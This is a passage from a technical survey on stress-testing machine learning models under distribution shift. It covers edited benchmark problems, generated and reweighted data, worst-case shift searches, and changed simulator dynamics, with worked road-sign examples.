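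A second student checked each answer, and the researchers reviewed every case where the model o1-mini disagreed with the recorded answer. That review would miss any wrong answer that o1-mini also gave.

| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
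| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models scored 5 to 32 points lower on the hard edits than on the originals. Most lost little on the simple edits. One exception was MetaMath-13B, which solved 32.3% of the originals that came from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their simple edits. On problems from MATH's test set, it scored 5.2% before the simple edit and 7.8% after. It had probably learned many of the training problems individually.

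The drop on the hard edits is more difficult to interpret. Huang and colleagues asked for edits that required harder mathematics, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes these edits as making the problems more complex. So even a model with no bad habits would probably lose some points.

Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to problems whose easier versions the model had solved, and checked how often a memorised method caused the error. They put the share at 40% for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only 20 solutions, a 95% interval around 40% runs from about 22% to 61%.

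One such error involved ten people at a round table, three of whom give presentations. The original problem is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard edit also requires the second presenter to sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the two conditions as the same and answered 1/12. But when Huang and colleagues ran the edited problem 20 times, the model answered correctly in half the runs, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, so a single run on a matched pair can be misleading.

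Huang and colleagues also tried showing each model the original problem and its solution before the edited one. This helped nearly all the models on the simple edits. On the hard edits, o1-mini solved 24 more problems but failed 24 it had solved without the example, so its score didn't change. They attribute the losses to the old solution misleading the model, although some of the changes in both directions are probably ordinary variation between runs.

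All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier. The evidence on newer models is better for edits that leave the method intact, such as the scrambled AIME problems that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly solved. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) edits the worked steps given to a model with a problem. Inserting a mathematical error lowered accuracy by 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for the large Qwen3 235B, but by 56% and 58% for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B. Neither test measures whether a model can detect that a familiar method no longer works, so it is unclear whether the older results on hard edits apply to current models.

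### Learning the change from pairs of records

Sometimes a tester has many examples of a change but no formula for it. Suppose fixed roadside cameras have photographed the same signs in clear air and in fog. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) shows how to train a model on such pairs and then use it to alter new records. The paper's examples include real scenes photographed under different lighting.

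They use a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which has three parts. Let x be the clear photograph and x̃ the foggy one.

- The encoder receives both photographs and describes the difference between them as a range of likely codes z, where a code is a list of numbers.
- The prior network receives only x and predicts which codes are likely.
- The decoder receives x and a code, and tries to reproduce x̃.

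Training adjusts all three to maximise

E[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x) )

E averages over codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The first term is large when the decoder reproduces the foggy photograph accurately. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that grows as the encoder's codes differ more from those the prior network predicts. Without this penalty, the encoder could store the whole foggy photograph in the code, and a code chosen without seeing that photograph would then be useless.

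After training, the tester no longer needs the encoder. For a new clear photograph, the tester draws a code near the centre of the prior network's prediction and passes it to the decoder. The neighbourhood is everything the decoder g can produce from codes within a chosen radius:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The radius ε limits how unusual a code may be, but it doesn't measure fog density. To grade the pictures by severity, a tester would have to measure the visibility in them.

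Wong and Kolter propose two checks using real pairs, which can be held out from training. The first finds the picture in S(x) closest to the real altered one and measures the remaining error. The second measures the average error of randomly drawn pictures, to see whether the model makes realistic changes often or only occasionally. On the lighting data, the first error was 0.006 and the second was 0.049. The second is larger because a random draw usually shows different lighting from the real photograph.

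These checks are better at finding missing changes than unwanted ones. A set containing every possible picture would pass the first check perfectly, even though most of its pictures would be useless. The second check would penalise such a set, but it could miss an occasional picture in which the number on the sign has changed.

The model can also learn unintended changes from the pairs. If the cameras took most of their foggy photographs in the early morning, it may learn to make pictures darker as well as foggier.

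Robey and colleagues (2020) developed a related method at about the same time, which learns to translate between two datasets without matched pairs. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The carmaker could use any collection of clear photographs and any collection of foggy ones. These are much easier to gather than matched pairs, but they increase the risk of unintended changes, because the network may copy any systematic difference between the collections. If the foggy photographs come from a different country, the network might change the signs as well as add fog.

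### Generators that follow a written description

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion can produce a shifted image from a description alone, such as "a photo of a plate in the grass", without any example of the shift. However, *Dataset Interfaces* shows that the results can be misleading.

The researchers wanted to know whether a grassy background would confuse a classifier trained on ImageNet. When they used that prompt, the classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. Taken at face value, this would mean grass makes the classifier almost useless.

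The actual cause was that the generated plates were nearly all empty, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. Stable Diffusion produced empty plates even for the plain prompt "a photo of a plate", and web searches for plates with utensils also returned empty ones. The researchers then generated plates that looked more like ImageNet's. The classifier's accuracy on these fell from 90% without grass to 75% with it. When they asked for empty plates instead, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, and the results again suggested that the missing food was the cause.

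The researchers used *textual inversion* to make pictures that resemble the reference data. A generator represents each word in a prompt as a list of numbers. Textual inversion leaves the generator unchanged and searches for a new list, in effect an invented word, that makes it reproduce a given set of pictures as well as possible. They did this for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using that class's training pictures. The invented word for "plate" can then replace the ordinary one in a prompt such as "a photo of a [plate] in the grass".

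They then filtered the pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Each picture had to match both its class and the shift. For the class, they set the threshold so that 80% of ImageNet's real validation pictures would pass. For the shift, they inspected pictures with different scores and chose the lowest score at which every picture they inspected showed the shift.

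Crowd workers looked through grids of pictures for the requested shift or the right object. They found both more often in the generated pictures than in those from web searches, and filtering raised both rates. However, this filter would probably not have caught the original problem, because an empty plate on grass matches both "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass".

This method also produces no strictly matched pairs, because every picture is new. The tester can only compare a group of ordinary generated plates with a group of plates on grass. *Dataset Interfaces* describes another method, D3S, which cuts the object out of a photograph, pastes it onto a new background, and uses the result to guide the generator. This should preserve more of the original record, though the generator can still redraw the object.

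Language models can also edit text this way, with similar problems. Golikov and colleagues avoid these models because their edits vary from run to run and may be invalid. Gardner and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a program usually needs to be able to do the task already before it can reliably make edits that change the right answer. They recommend leaving such edits to people and automating the easier ones.

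### Checking the edited records

The tester first checks whether the intended change happened. For a fixed transformation, the tester can measure the change directly, for example by confirming that contrast halved. For a generated picture, a person or a model other than the one under test has to look for the change. Otherwise, the tested model's mistakes could determine which records stay in the test set.

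Unintended changes are harder to find because testers don't know in advance what to look for. A useful control is to run the same software without requesting a change. The tester passes the reference records through it, or asks the generator for the plain object, and runs the model on the output. If the score has already fallen, the software is causing at least part of the drop. This control would have revealed the problem in the plate example, because the classifier did badly on Stable Diffusion's plates whatever setting was in the prompt.

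If the control shows a problem, the tester can compare the altered records with the reference records, list the differences, and then vary each suspected cause separately. For example, plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, make four combinations, which are enough to separate the effect of the food from that of the grass.

People should then answer a random sample of the edited records from scratch, without seeing the model's output or the recorded answer, which they may accept too easily. Some unedited records should be mixed in, because people make mistakes and reference labels can be wrong. In the study by Gardner and colleagues, people disagreed with 5.7% of the original film-review labels, so a similar rate on edited reviews would not suggest that the edits had introduced errors.

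Suppose the carmaker makes 10,000 photographs in light fog, and the classifier's score falls from 90% to 86%. Reviewers examine a random 200 of the foggy photographs and find 10 invalid ones, in which the program has hidden the sign or blurred its number beyond reading. The estimated share of invalid records is 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, shows how far off this estimate could be:

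[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.05, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%.

To see what this does to the score, let v be the share of invalid photographs, a the accuracy on valid ones and b the accuracy on invalid ones:

observed score = (1 − v) × a + v × b

If the classifier gets every invalid photograph wrong, b is 0. With v at 5%, its accuracy on the valid photographs is then 0.86 / 0.95, or 90.5%, slightly higher than its score in clear air. The invalid photographs could therefore explain the whole 4-point drop. At the two ends of the interval, the accuracy on valid photographs would be about 88% or 95%. But if the classifier does as well on the invalid photographs as on the valid ones, perhaps by guessing from the shape of the sign, the whole drop is real.

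Reviewing 800 photographs instead of 200 would narrow the interval to roughly 4% to 7%, if the rate stayed at 5%. But the carmaker still wouldn't know how many of the lost points came from invalid photographs. It would learn more by reviewing every matched pair in which the classifier was right on one version and wrong on the other, since only these pairs affect the difference in score. The reviewers should see them mixed with pairs in which the classifier was right on both versions or wrong on both, so that they can't tell which photographs it got wrong. Reviewing only the new failures would bias the result in the classifier's favour, because it would remove invalid records that lowered the score and leave in any that raised it.

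The tester should report how many records the checks removed for each kind of change and each severity. In *Dataset Interfaces*, the filters rejected about 20% of the pictures on grass, 41% of those in fog, 52% of those in rain, and 70% of those that had to include a person. The researchers left out any class with fewer than five remaining pictures, and compared each shift with ordinary generated pictures of the same classes. This comparison keeps the mix of classes equal, but the remaining pictures may still be easier than the rejected ones. If CLIP can clearly recognise a plate through the rain, other classifiers probably can too, so a high rejection rate can make a shift look less harmful than it is.

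## Reweighting a dataset and finding the smallest harmful shift

Importance weighting, used earlier to estimate a model's current score, produces a new distribution without editing any records. The neighbourhood is then a set of distributions around the reference distribution. A tester who knows what the new conditions look like can weight the records to match them and estimate the model's score there. Otherwise, the tester can search the neighbourhood for the smallest shift that would raise the model's error to an unacceptable level.

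### Importance weighting

Suppose 800 of the carmaker's 1,000 clear-day photographs show a nearby sign and 200 show a distant one. The classifier misclassifies 5% of the nearby signs and 30% of the distant ones, so its overall error is 10%. The carmaker now wants to use the classifier on faster roads. According to camera logs, half the signs there are distant, but nobody has labelled the new photographs.

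Let P be the reference distribution and Q the new one. Importance weighting gives each reference record with input x the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) say how common that input is under P and Q. A distant sign gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a nearby sign gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The weighted error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30%, or 17.5%.

This works because

E_Q[ loss ] = E_P[ w(X) × loss ]

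The average on the right counts each input in proportion to p(x). Multiplying by q(x)/p(x) cancels p(x), so each input counts in proportion to q(x) instead. *proxymate* (2026) gives two conditions for this identity. The relationship between input and answer must be the same under P and Q, and a data fault such as the failed join can change it. The reference data must also contain every kind of input that occurs under Q, because reweighting cannot add missing photographs.

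The first condition is strict here because the weights depend only on distance. The estimate of 17.5% is right only if distant signs on fast roads are as hard to read as the distant signs in the reference dataset. If motorway signs are larger, the true error may be lower.

Uneven weights also make an estimate less precise. The usual warning sign is a small effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

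The effective sample size ranges from 1, when a single record has all the weight, to the full number of records, when they all count equally. In the example it is 640, so the weighted error is roughly as precise as an error rate from 640 unweighted photographs. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs had shown distant signs, each would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

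*Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), which concerns rare financial losses, also reports the largest share of total weight held by any one record. With 10 distant signs, each holds 5%, so a single wrong label could move the estimated error by 5 percentage points. When the effective sample size is small, *proxymate* suggests labelling some records from the new conditions, asking a narrower question, or checking how much the answer depends on the assumptions. A large effective sample size shows only that the weights are fairly even, and they could still be wrong.

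With hundreds of input variables, the tester has to estimate the weights, and some may be enormous. One remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and keeping the variance down. In the road-sign example, taking the square root of each weight raises the effective sample size from 640 to 900. But it also reduces the distant signs' share of the weighted data from half to a third, which lowers the estimated error from 17.5% to 13.3%.

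The full correction can even be worse than no correction. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) predicted students' mathematics scores in a population that differed moderately from the training population. It tried several ways of weighting the training data, but the unweighted model predicted better than all the weighted ones. The paper concluded that the added variance had outweighed the reduction in bias. These weights were for training, but weighting test data can cause the same problem when estimating a model's error.

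### The smallest shift that reaches a limit

Importance weighting requires some knowledge of the new conditions. Without it, a tester could choose a maximum size of shift and find the highest error within it, but few people know what size is reasonable. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) instead propose choosing the highest acceptable error and finding the smallest shift that reaches it. They compare this with an argument about smoking. Researchers believed that smoking causes lung cancer partly because any hidden factor that could explain the link would have to be implausibly strong.

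They measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that served as a penalty in Wong and Kolter's training objective:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q ln(q/p)

The sum runs over the possible records, and the result is 0 when Q and P are the same. The *stability* of a model at a limit r is

I(r) = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[loss] ≥ r }

The infimum, "inf", is the smallest value that any distribution Q can reach or approach while its expected loss is at least r.

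Suppose the carmaker will accept an error of up to 20%. The classifier's error on the reference data is 10%, so its mistakes have to go from 10% of the weight to 20%, and its correct answers from 90% to 80%. The cheapest way to do this is to double the weight of every mistake and multiply the weight of every correct answer by 8/9. The divergence is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044

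In general, the most damaging distribution multiplies each record's weight by a factor proportional to exp(λ × loss), with λ just large enough for the average loss to reach r. In this example, λ is about 0.81, so the factor for a mistake is 2.25 times the factor for a correct answer.

The number also gives an upper bound on the chance of this many mistakes in a random sample, a result from the branch of probability called large deviations theory. If the carmaker drew 100 photographs at random from the reference distribution, the probability of 20 or more mistakes would be at most exp(−100 × 0.044), or about 1.2%.

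However, the calculation uses only the error rate and the limit, so every model with a 10% error rate gets 0.044, whether it makes all its mistakes on distant signs or makes them at random. The shift is also very odd, because the photographs that this classifier gets wrong become twice as common, whatever they show.

A loss with more than two values can distinguish models with the same average loss, because some models have more very large losses than others. Namkoong and colleagues compare three policies for choosing a server's next job, where a job's loss grows with the square of the time it spends in the system. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had a slightly lower average loss than a simple rule (1,869 against 1,904), but its stability was slightly lower (0.225 against 0.236). When the researchers simulated five changes in how fast jobs arrived or how fast the server worked,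 the simple rule performed better.

### Letting only some things change

To get a useful answer for an error rate, the tester has to restrict the search. The carmaker could allow only the shares of nearby and distant signs to change, while keeping the error rate within each group fixed. If b is the share of distant signs, the error is

(1 − b) × 5% + b × 30%

This reaches 20% when b is 60%. The divergence between the new shares and the old ones is

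0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38

This is more than eight times the unrestricted figure. It also separates models that have the same overall error:

| Error on nearby signs | Error on distant signs | Overall error | Share of distant signs at which error reaches 20% | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | Never | Infinite |

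For the carmaker, the share is probably more useful than the divergence. An engineer can judge whether 60% of the signs on a planned route would be distant, but a divergence of 0.38 is hard to interpret on its own. The last model is safe only from changes in these two shares, so its error could still rise if fog made both kinds of sign harder to read.

Namkoong and colleagues applied a similar restriction to the US National Health Interview Survey. They trained three classifiers on data from 2015 to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. The classifiers used 396 variables, but the researchers let the distribution of only ten core variables change, including health status, working hours and home visits by healthcare professionals. For each classifier, they trained another model to estimate its error rate for people with given values of these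 ten variables, then used those estimates to search for the smallest harmful shift. The search could therefore give more weight to types of people for whom the classifier did badly, but not to its individual mistakes.

They set the limit at an error of 44%, about three times the error in 2015:

| Model | Error in 2015 (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9 | 0.638 |
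| Random forest | 15.3 | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0 | 0.965 |

The error rates are almost the same, but LightGBM has the lowest stability. On survey data from later years, up to 2018, its performance fell substantially while that of the other two models held steady. The researchers found that LightGBM relied too much on the number of home visits, which changed a lot over time. The drop is good evidence for the stability measure, because the researchers calculated the stability figures without using the later data.

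The measure did less well at comparing the other two models. Logistic regression was much more stable than the random forest by this measure, but they performed about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that the measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons, even with only ten variables allowed to change. The estimates can also be less precise when the limit is high, since they then depend on the few records with the largest losses.

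### Moving records as well as reweighting them

Reweighting cannot produce a record that is missing from the reference data. If every reference photograph is sharp, for example, no set of weights will produce a blurred one. The KL divergence is infinite for any Q that contains a missing record, so the search excludes every such Q. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, therefore let the search change the records themselves as well as their weights.

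Every record starts with a weight of 1. If the search moves a record from x̂ to x and changes its weight to w, the cost is

θ₁ × w × ‖x − x̂‖² + θ₂ × φ(w)

The first term is the cost of moving the record, which grows with the squared distance between the old and new inputs. The second is the cost of changing its weight. One choice for φ is w ln w − w + 1, which is 0 when w is 1 and rises as w moves away from 1 in either direction. Since the weights must average 1, the average of this φ over the records is the KL divergence. The goal is to find the lowest average cost at which the weighted average loss reaches the limit r. Blanchet and colleagues give any change of label an infinite cost, so each record keeps its original label.

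The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ set the penalties for moving records and for reweighting them. When θ₁ is infinite, no record can move and only reweighting is possible, while an infinite θ₂ fixes the weights, so the search can only move records. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant, so lowering the penalty on one kind of change raises it on the other. Penalizing changes by how far probability has to move comes from optimal transport, which appeared earlier as a way to copy labels between similar records.

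The most damaging distribution has a fairly simple form. Each record moves to the input x* that maximises

h × loss(x) − θ₁ × ‖x − x̂‖²

and its new weight is proportional to

exp( ( h × loss(x*) − θ₁ × ‖x* − x̂‖² ) / θ₂ )

The number h sets the weight of a rise in loss relative to the penalty for a move. The algorithm adjusts h until the average loss reaches r.

Take three records, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Let θ₁ be 1, θ₂ be 0.25 and h be 0.5. The model already gets the first record wrong, so the record stays where it is and scores 0.5. The model gets the second record right, but moving the record a squared distance of 0.25 would make the prediction wrong. That move adds 0.5 to the score and subtracts 0.25, so the record moves and scores 0.25. The third record would have to move a squared distance of 4, which would add 0.5 and subtract 4, so it stays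 and scores 0.

Dividing the scores by θ₂ gives 2, 1 and 0, so the weights are proportional to e², e and 1. Scaled to average 1, they are about 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. The error has risen from 33% to 91%, partly because one record moved and partly because the wrong predictions now count for more.

Blanchet and colleagues plotted the effect on 200 artificial points in two classes. When the search could only reweight points, it put a lot of weight on a few near the boundary between the classes. When it could only move points, it moved many of them a long way. When it could do both, it moved points moderately and weighted them more evenly, which the researchers consider a more reasonable picture of a shift.

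They then used the measure on data about income and health insurance in California and COVID-19 deaths in Brazil, comparing ordinary neural networks with networks trained with one of two robust methods. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss, gave the most stable networks when the measure put a small penalty on moving records. A method that gives extra weight to high-loss records did best when the penalty on reweighting was small. This suggests that the measure works as intended, but the test is mild because the two training methods optimise expressions very similar to parts of the measure.

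The results for single variables are more informative. Blanchet and colleagues let only one variable change at a time, then looked for the variables that needed the smallest change to bring the error to 40%. In the income data, both the neural network and a logistic regression were notably sensitive to the variable recording whether someone was American Indian. The neural network's accuracy was 82% overall but only 72% for the racial group where it did worst. Adversarial training on that variable alone improved accuracy for this group more than adversarial training on all the racial variables did.

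In the COVID-19 data on 6,882 patients, both models were very sensitive to age. The logistic regression had high accuracy for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but its F1 scores, averaged over the two outcomes, were low. It seems to have predicted survival for most young patients and death for most old ones, largely regardless of their symptoms. Training a separate model for each age group raised these F1 scores substantially.

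Because the labels are fixed, the measure represents errors in recording patients' ages better than it represents a real rise in their ages, which would probably also raise the number of deaths.

### Changing a named mechanism

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, model a shift as a change in the process that produces the data. The tester names a mechanism that might change, such as a hospital's policy on ordering laboratory tests, and describes the change with a few numbers, δ, while all other mechanisms stay fixed. The *parametric robustness set* contains every distribution that results from values of δ within chosen limits.

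The running example is a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a test, and the result if there is one. Doctors order tests more often for sick patients, so the order itself helps predict disease. In one simulation, doctors order tests for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. The shift adds δ to the log-odds of a test, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the doctor orders one. A single δ for everyone represents a general rise or fall in testing, while separate values for sick and healthy patients let testing change differently in each group.

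In this simulation, a small increase in testing slightly improved the model's predictions, and a large increase made them worse. A decrease did more damage than an increase of the same size. A single distance from the reference would not show this effect of direction.

To find the worst δ, the tester could reweight the data for each candidate and compare the results. But the weights can become very uneven, and the search is difficult when δ contains many numbers. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation instead:

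expected loss ≈ L + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

L is the loss on the reference data. The vector g and matrix H describe how the loss changes near δ = 0, and the tester can estimate both from the reference data without calculating weights. For a simple shift in one variable, g is the average covariance between the loss and that variable among records that have the same values for its causes. If a model makes more mistakes on patients who have had a test than on otherwise similar patients who haven't, g is positive, and a small increase in testing will raise the error.

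In the road sign example, suppose δ changes the log-odds that a sign is distant, and 20% of signs are distant at δ = 0. Then g is 0.04 and H is 0.024. At δ = 1, the share of distant signs rises to about 40%, and the approximation gives an error of 15.2%, close to the true 15.1%. At the δ that brings the share to 60%, it gives 21.0% instead of 20%. At δ = 4, it gives 45%, which is impossible because a dataset of only distant signs has an error of 30%. The method therefore suits small shifts, and the tester should check the result by reweighting or producing new data.

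Thams and colleagues did the latter in their image study. They generated artificial faces with attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick, and trained a classifier to predict gender from the pictures. The shift had 31 parameters, which changed how likely each attribute was given the attributes that cause it in their model. Because they controlled the generator, they could make pictures from the shifted distribution and measure the classifier's true accuracy on them.

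Across 100 simulations, the worst shifts the method found lowered average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, while the approximation had predicted 86.3%. In a typical case, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, the share of young men who were bald fell from 37.8% to 21.4%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This suggests that the classifier used baldness and lipstick as clues to gender. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

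Searching with importance weights worked less well. It found milder shifts, under which the model's true accuracy was 88.9%, although the weighted estimate was 82.1%. Thams and colleagues suggest that the search settled on shifts where the noisy estimate happened to be too low. A tester who searches many possible shifts should therefore measure the chosen one again on data not used in the search.

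The size of the drop depends heavily on the limit on δ. When the researchers quadrupled the limit, the average drop rose from 3.8 points to 23. The artificial population is also unrealistic, since more than a third of its young men are bald. The study is better evidence that the method can find a classifier's shortcuts than that these particular shifts would occur.

### Generating the worst-case records

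Some newer methods produce the harmful records directly. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025), Cheng, Xie and colleagues look for a map T that moves each record x to a new place T(x), and choose it to maximise

E[ loss(T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖² / (2γ) ]

A larger γ lowers the penalty on long moves. Older methods solve this problem separately for each record. Cheng and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the solutions, so it can also alter records that were not in its training data. They train the classifier at the same time, but a tester with a finished model would keep that model fixed and train only the network that alters the records.

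They tried this on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The map changed each image's code in a variational autoencoder. A small change to this code is more likely to produce a sensible picture than a small change to the pixels. On test images, the network gradually turned digits into shapes that resembled a different digit.

Once a 3 has turned into a convincing 8, its old label is wrong. A search for the highest loss will favour such invalid records, because changing the true class without changing the label is a very effective way to raise the loss. Reviewers would therefore probably find them concentrated among the apparent failures.

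*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) lets the tester set a condition in advance, such as a higher average age, and finds the nearest distribution that meets it. It measures distance with Wasserstein-2, which is based on the average squared distance that records have to move.

To change one average with the smallest average squared move, the tester adds the same amount to every record. Suppose three people are aged 20, 40 and 60, and the tester wants to raise their average age from 40 to 45. Adding five years to each gives an average squared move of 25. Adding 15 years to the oldest alone would also raise the average to 45, but the average squared move would be 75.

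Monteiro and Loubes applied this to records of 48,842 people, with models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The models predicted high incomes more often as the average age rose to about 50. The researchers could not measure accuracy because they had no true incomes for the altered people, so a change in the predictions might have been correct.

They present closeness in this distance as a way to keep the altered data plausible, but it doesn't guarantee plausibility. Adding five years to everyone's age leaves their education, marital status and working hours unchanged, whereas an older population would probably differ in all three. Reweighting towards the older people already in the data would preserve the links between these variables, if there were enough of them.

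### When the worst nearby distribution is implausible

A search for the most harmful distribution can easily find one that would never occur. In the example from Thams and colleagues, the worst unrestricted change in testing policy is for doctors to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. A competing method, which looks within each type of patient for the part of the population on which the model performs worst, gives the same policy whenever that part is smaller than 27%. A model that fails under this policy might still be safe in any real hospital.

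Namkoong and colleagues accept that considering every possible shift may often be too conservative, and recommend using knowledge of the field to narrow the search. Thams and colleagues do this by limiting how much the policy change can differ between sick and healthy patients. The carmaker does it by letting only the share of distant signs change.

Restricting the search answers the objection, but it changes what a pass means. In an unrestricted search, a pass means that the model stays below the limit for every distribution within some distance of the reference, including shifts nobody thought of. A pass in a restricted search covers only the kinds of shift the search allows, and Thams and colleagues warn that it may be misleadingly optimistic. A failure is more useful after a restricted search, because the tester can say what would have to change and ask whether that change might happen.

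There is some evidence that tests of named changes can match results on real data. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares generated versions of medical images with real images from different scanners and from patients of a different recorded sex. The generated images correctly showed whether performance would rise or fall in every combination of model and shift for scanner changes, and in 83% of combinations for recorded sex. Because these tests did not search for the worst change, they support restricting the shift to named changes but not the search itself.

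A tester can also compare the harmful shift with past records. Suppose the carmaker finds that distant signs have never made up more than 30% of the signs on any route its cars have driven. The classifier's error at that share would be 12.5%, and the share would have to double for the error to reach the 20% limit. If the company plans to enter a country with long, straight motorways, it could count the distant signs on a sample of roads there before labelling any photographs.

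## Changing the rules of a system that evolves over time

Editing and reweighting treat each record separately. But in a recorded sequence, each state leads to the next, so a change in the dynamics alters every later state.

In the earlier example of a car braking for a stop sign on a wet road, suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when it starts to brake. Its speed drops by 8 metres per second each second on a dry road, but by only 4 on a wet one. After t seconds, the car has travelled 20t − 4t² metres on the dry road and 20t − 2t² on the wet road. The difference is 2t², or 2 metres after one second and 8 metres after two. The car stops after 25 metres on the dry road and after 50 on the wet one.

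Editing the frames of a dry-road recording can't reproduce this, because the driving software would also have reacted to its camera input on the wet road. It might have braked harder when the sign came up too fast, for example, and the recording has no frames from a car that braked harder.

If F stands for the dynamics, s for a state and a for an action, the recorded sequence is

s₁ = F(s₀, a₀), s₂ = F(s₁, a₁), and so on.

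Under a new rule F′, the first step gives s′₁ = F′(s₀, a₀). The second step gives s′₂ = F′(s′₁, a′₁), where the rule, the state and probably the action all differ from the recording. Only the starting state s₀ carries over, so the tester has to regenerate the rest of the sequence.

A matched pair here is two runs that start in the same state, one under the old rule and one under the new rule. If the system involves randomness, such as gusts of wind, both runs should use the same random draws. The expected answer depends on the model's task. A driving controller still has to stop before the line, so the original success criterion applies. For a model that predicts the system's next state, the correct answers change and come from the run under the new rule.

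In a **closed-loop test**, the model's actions change what it observes next. A prediction model that controls nothing can also have a loop if its outputs become its next inputs. For example, if a weather model starts each forecast from the previous one, a small error in the first step can grow over the following steps.

### Changing a simulator's parameters

The most direct method is to change a parameter in a simulator and rerun it from the starting states in the reference data. The carmaker could halve the friction between tyres and road, or make the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, which adds 4 metres to the stopping distance at this speed.

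A simulator shows the effect of a change only if its equations include that effect. In the simplest equation for braking, the friction force is proportional to the vehicle's mass, so the mass cancels out and a loaded van stops as quickly as an empty one. A tester who doubled the mass in such a simulator would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the controller handles heavy loads well.

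In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the dynamics of four simulated control tasks to test *world models*, which predict the results of possible actions so that a planner can choose between them. In their model, an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, a predictor estimates how a block of five actions would change that list, and a reward head estimates the score of the resulting state. The planner uses the model to predict the results of many action sequences, carries out the first block of the best one, and then plans again.

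The researchers trained one model for each task on 3,000 episodes under the original dynamics. They made two changes to each task but kept the same camera view, starting states and scoring. In the block-pushing task, one change turned every command by 90 degrees, and the other made the block slide at right angles to its normal direction without altering the commands. In the doorway and jointed-arm tasks, the researchers turned commands by an angle that depended on the position of the agent or the arm. For the robot arm, one change mixed the three directions of movement, and the other delayed each command by one step and swapped the directions.

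The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. "Frozen" means the original model did not learn during the test. The last column gives the scores of a comparison model that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes under the changed dynamics.

| Task and change | Frozen, no change | Frozen, after the change | Trained under the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block: commands turned | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
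| Push a block: block slides sideways | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Go through a doorway: turn varies across the room | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Go through a doorway: turn varies in both directions | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Move a jointed arm: first turning rule | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Move a jointed arm: second turning rule | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Reach above a cube: directions mixed | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
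| Reach above a cube: delay and swap | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

The drops are hard to interpret without the last column, because a lower score can mean that the model is brittle or that the task has become harder. In the last six rows, the comparison model scored about as well under the changed dynamics as the frozen model had under the old ones. The tasks were therefore still doable, and the frozen model's score dropped because it failed to cope with the new rule.

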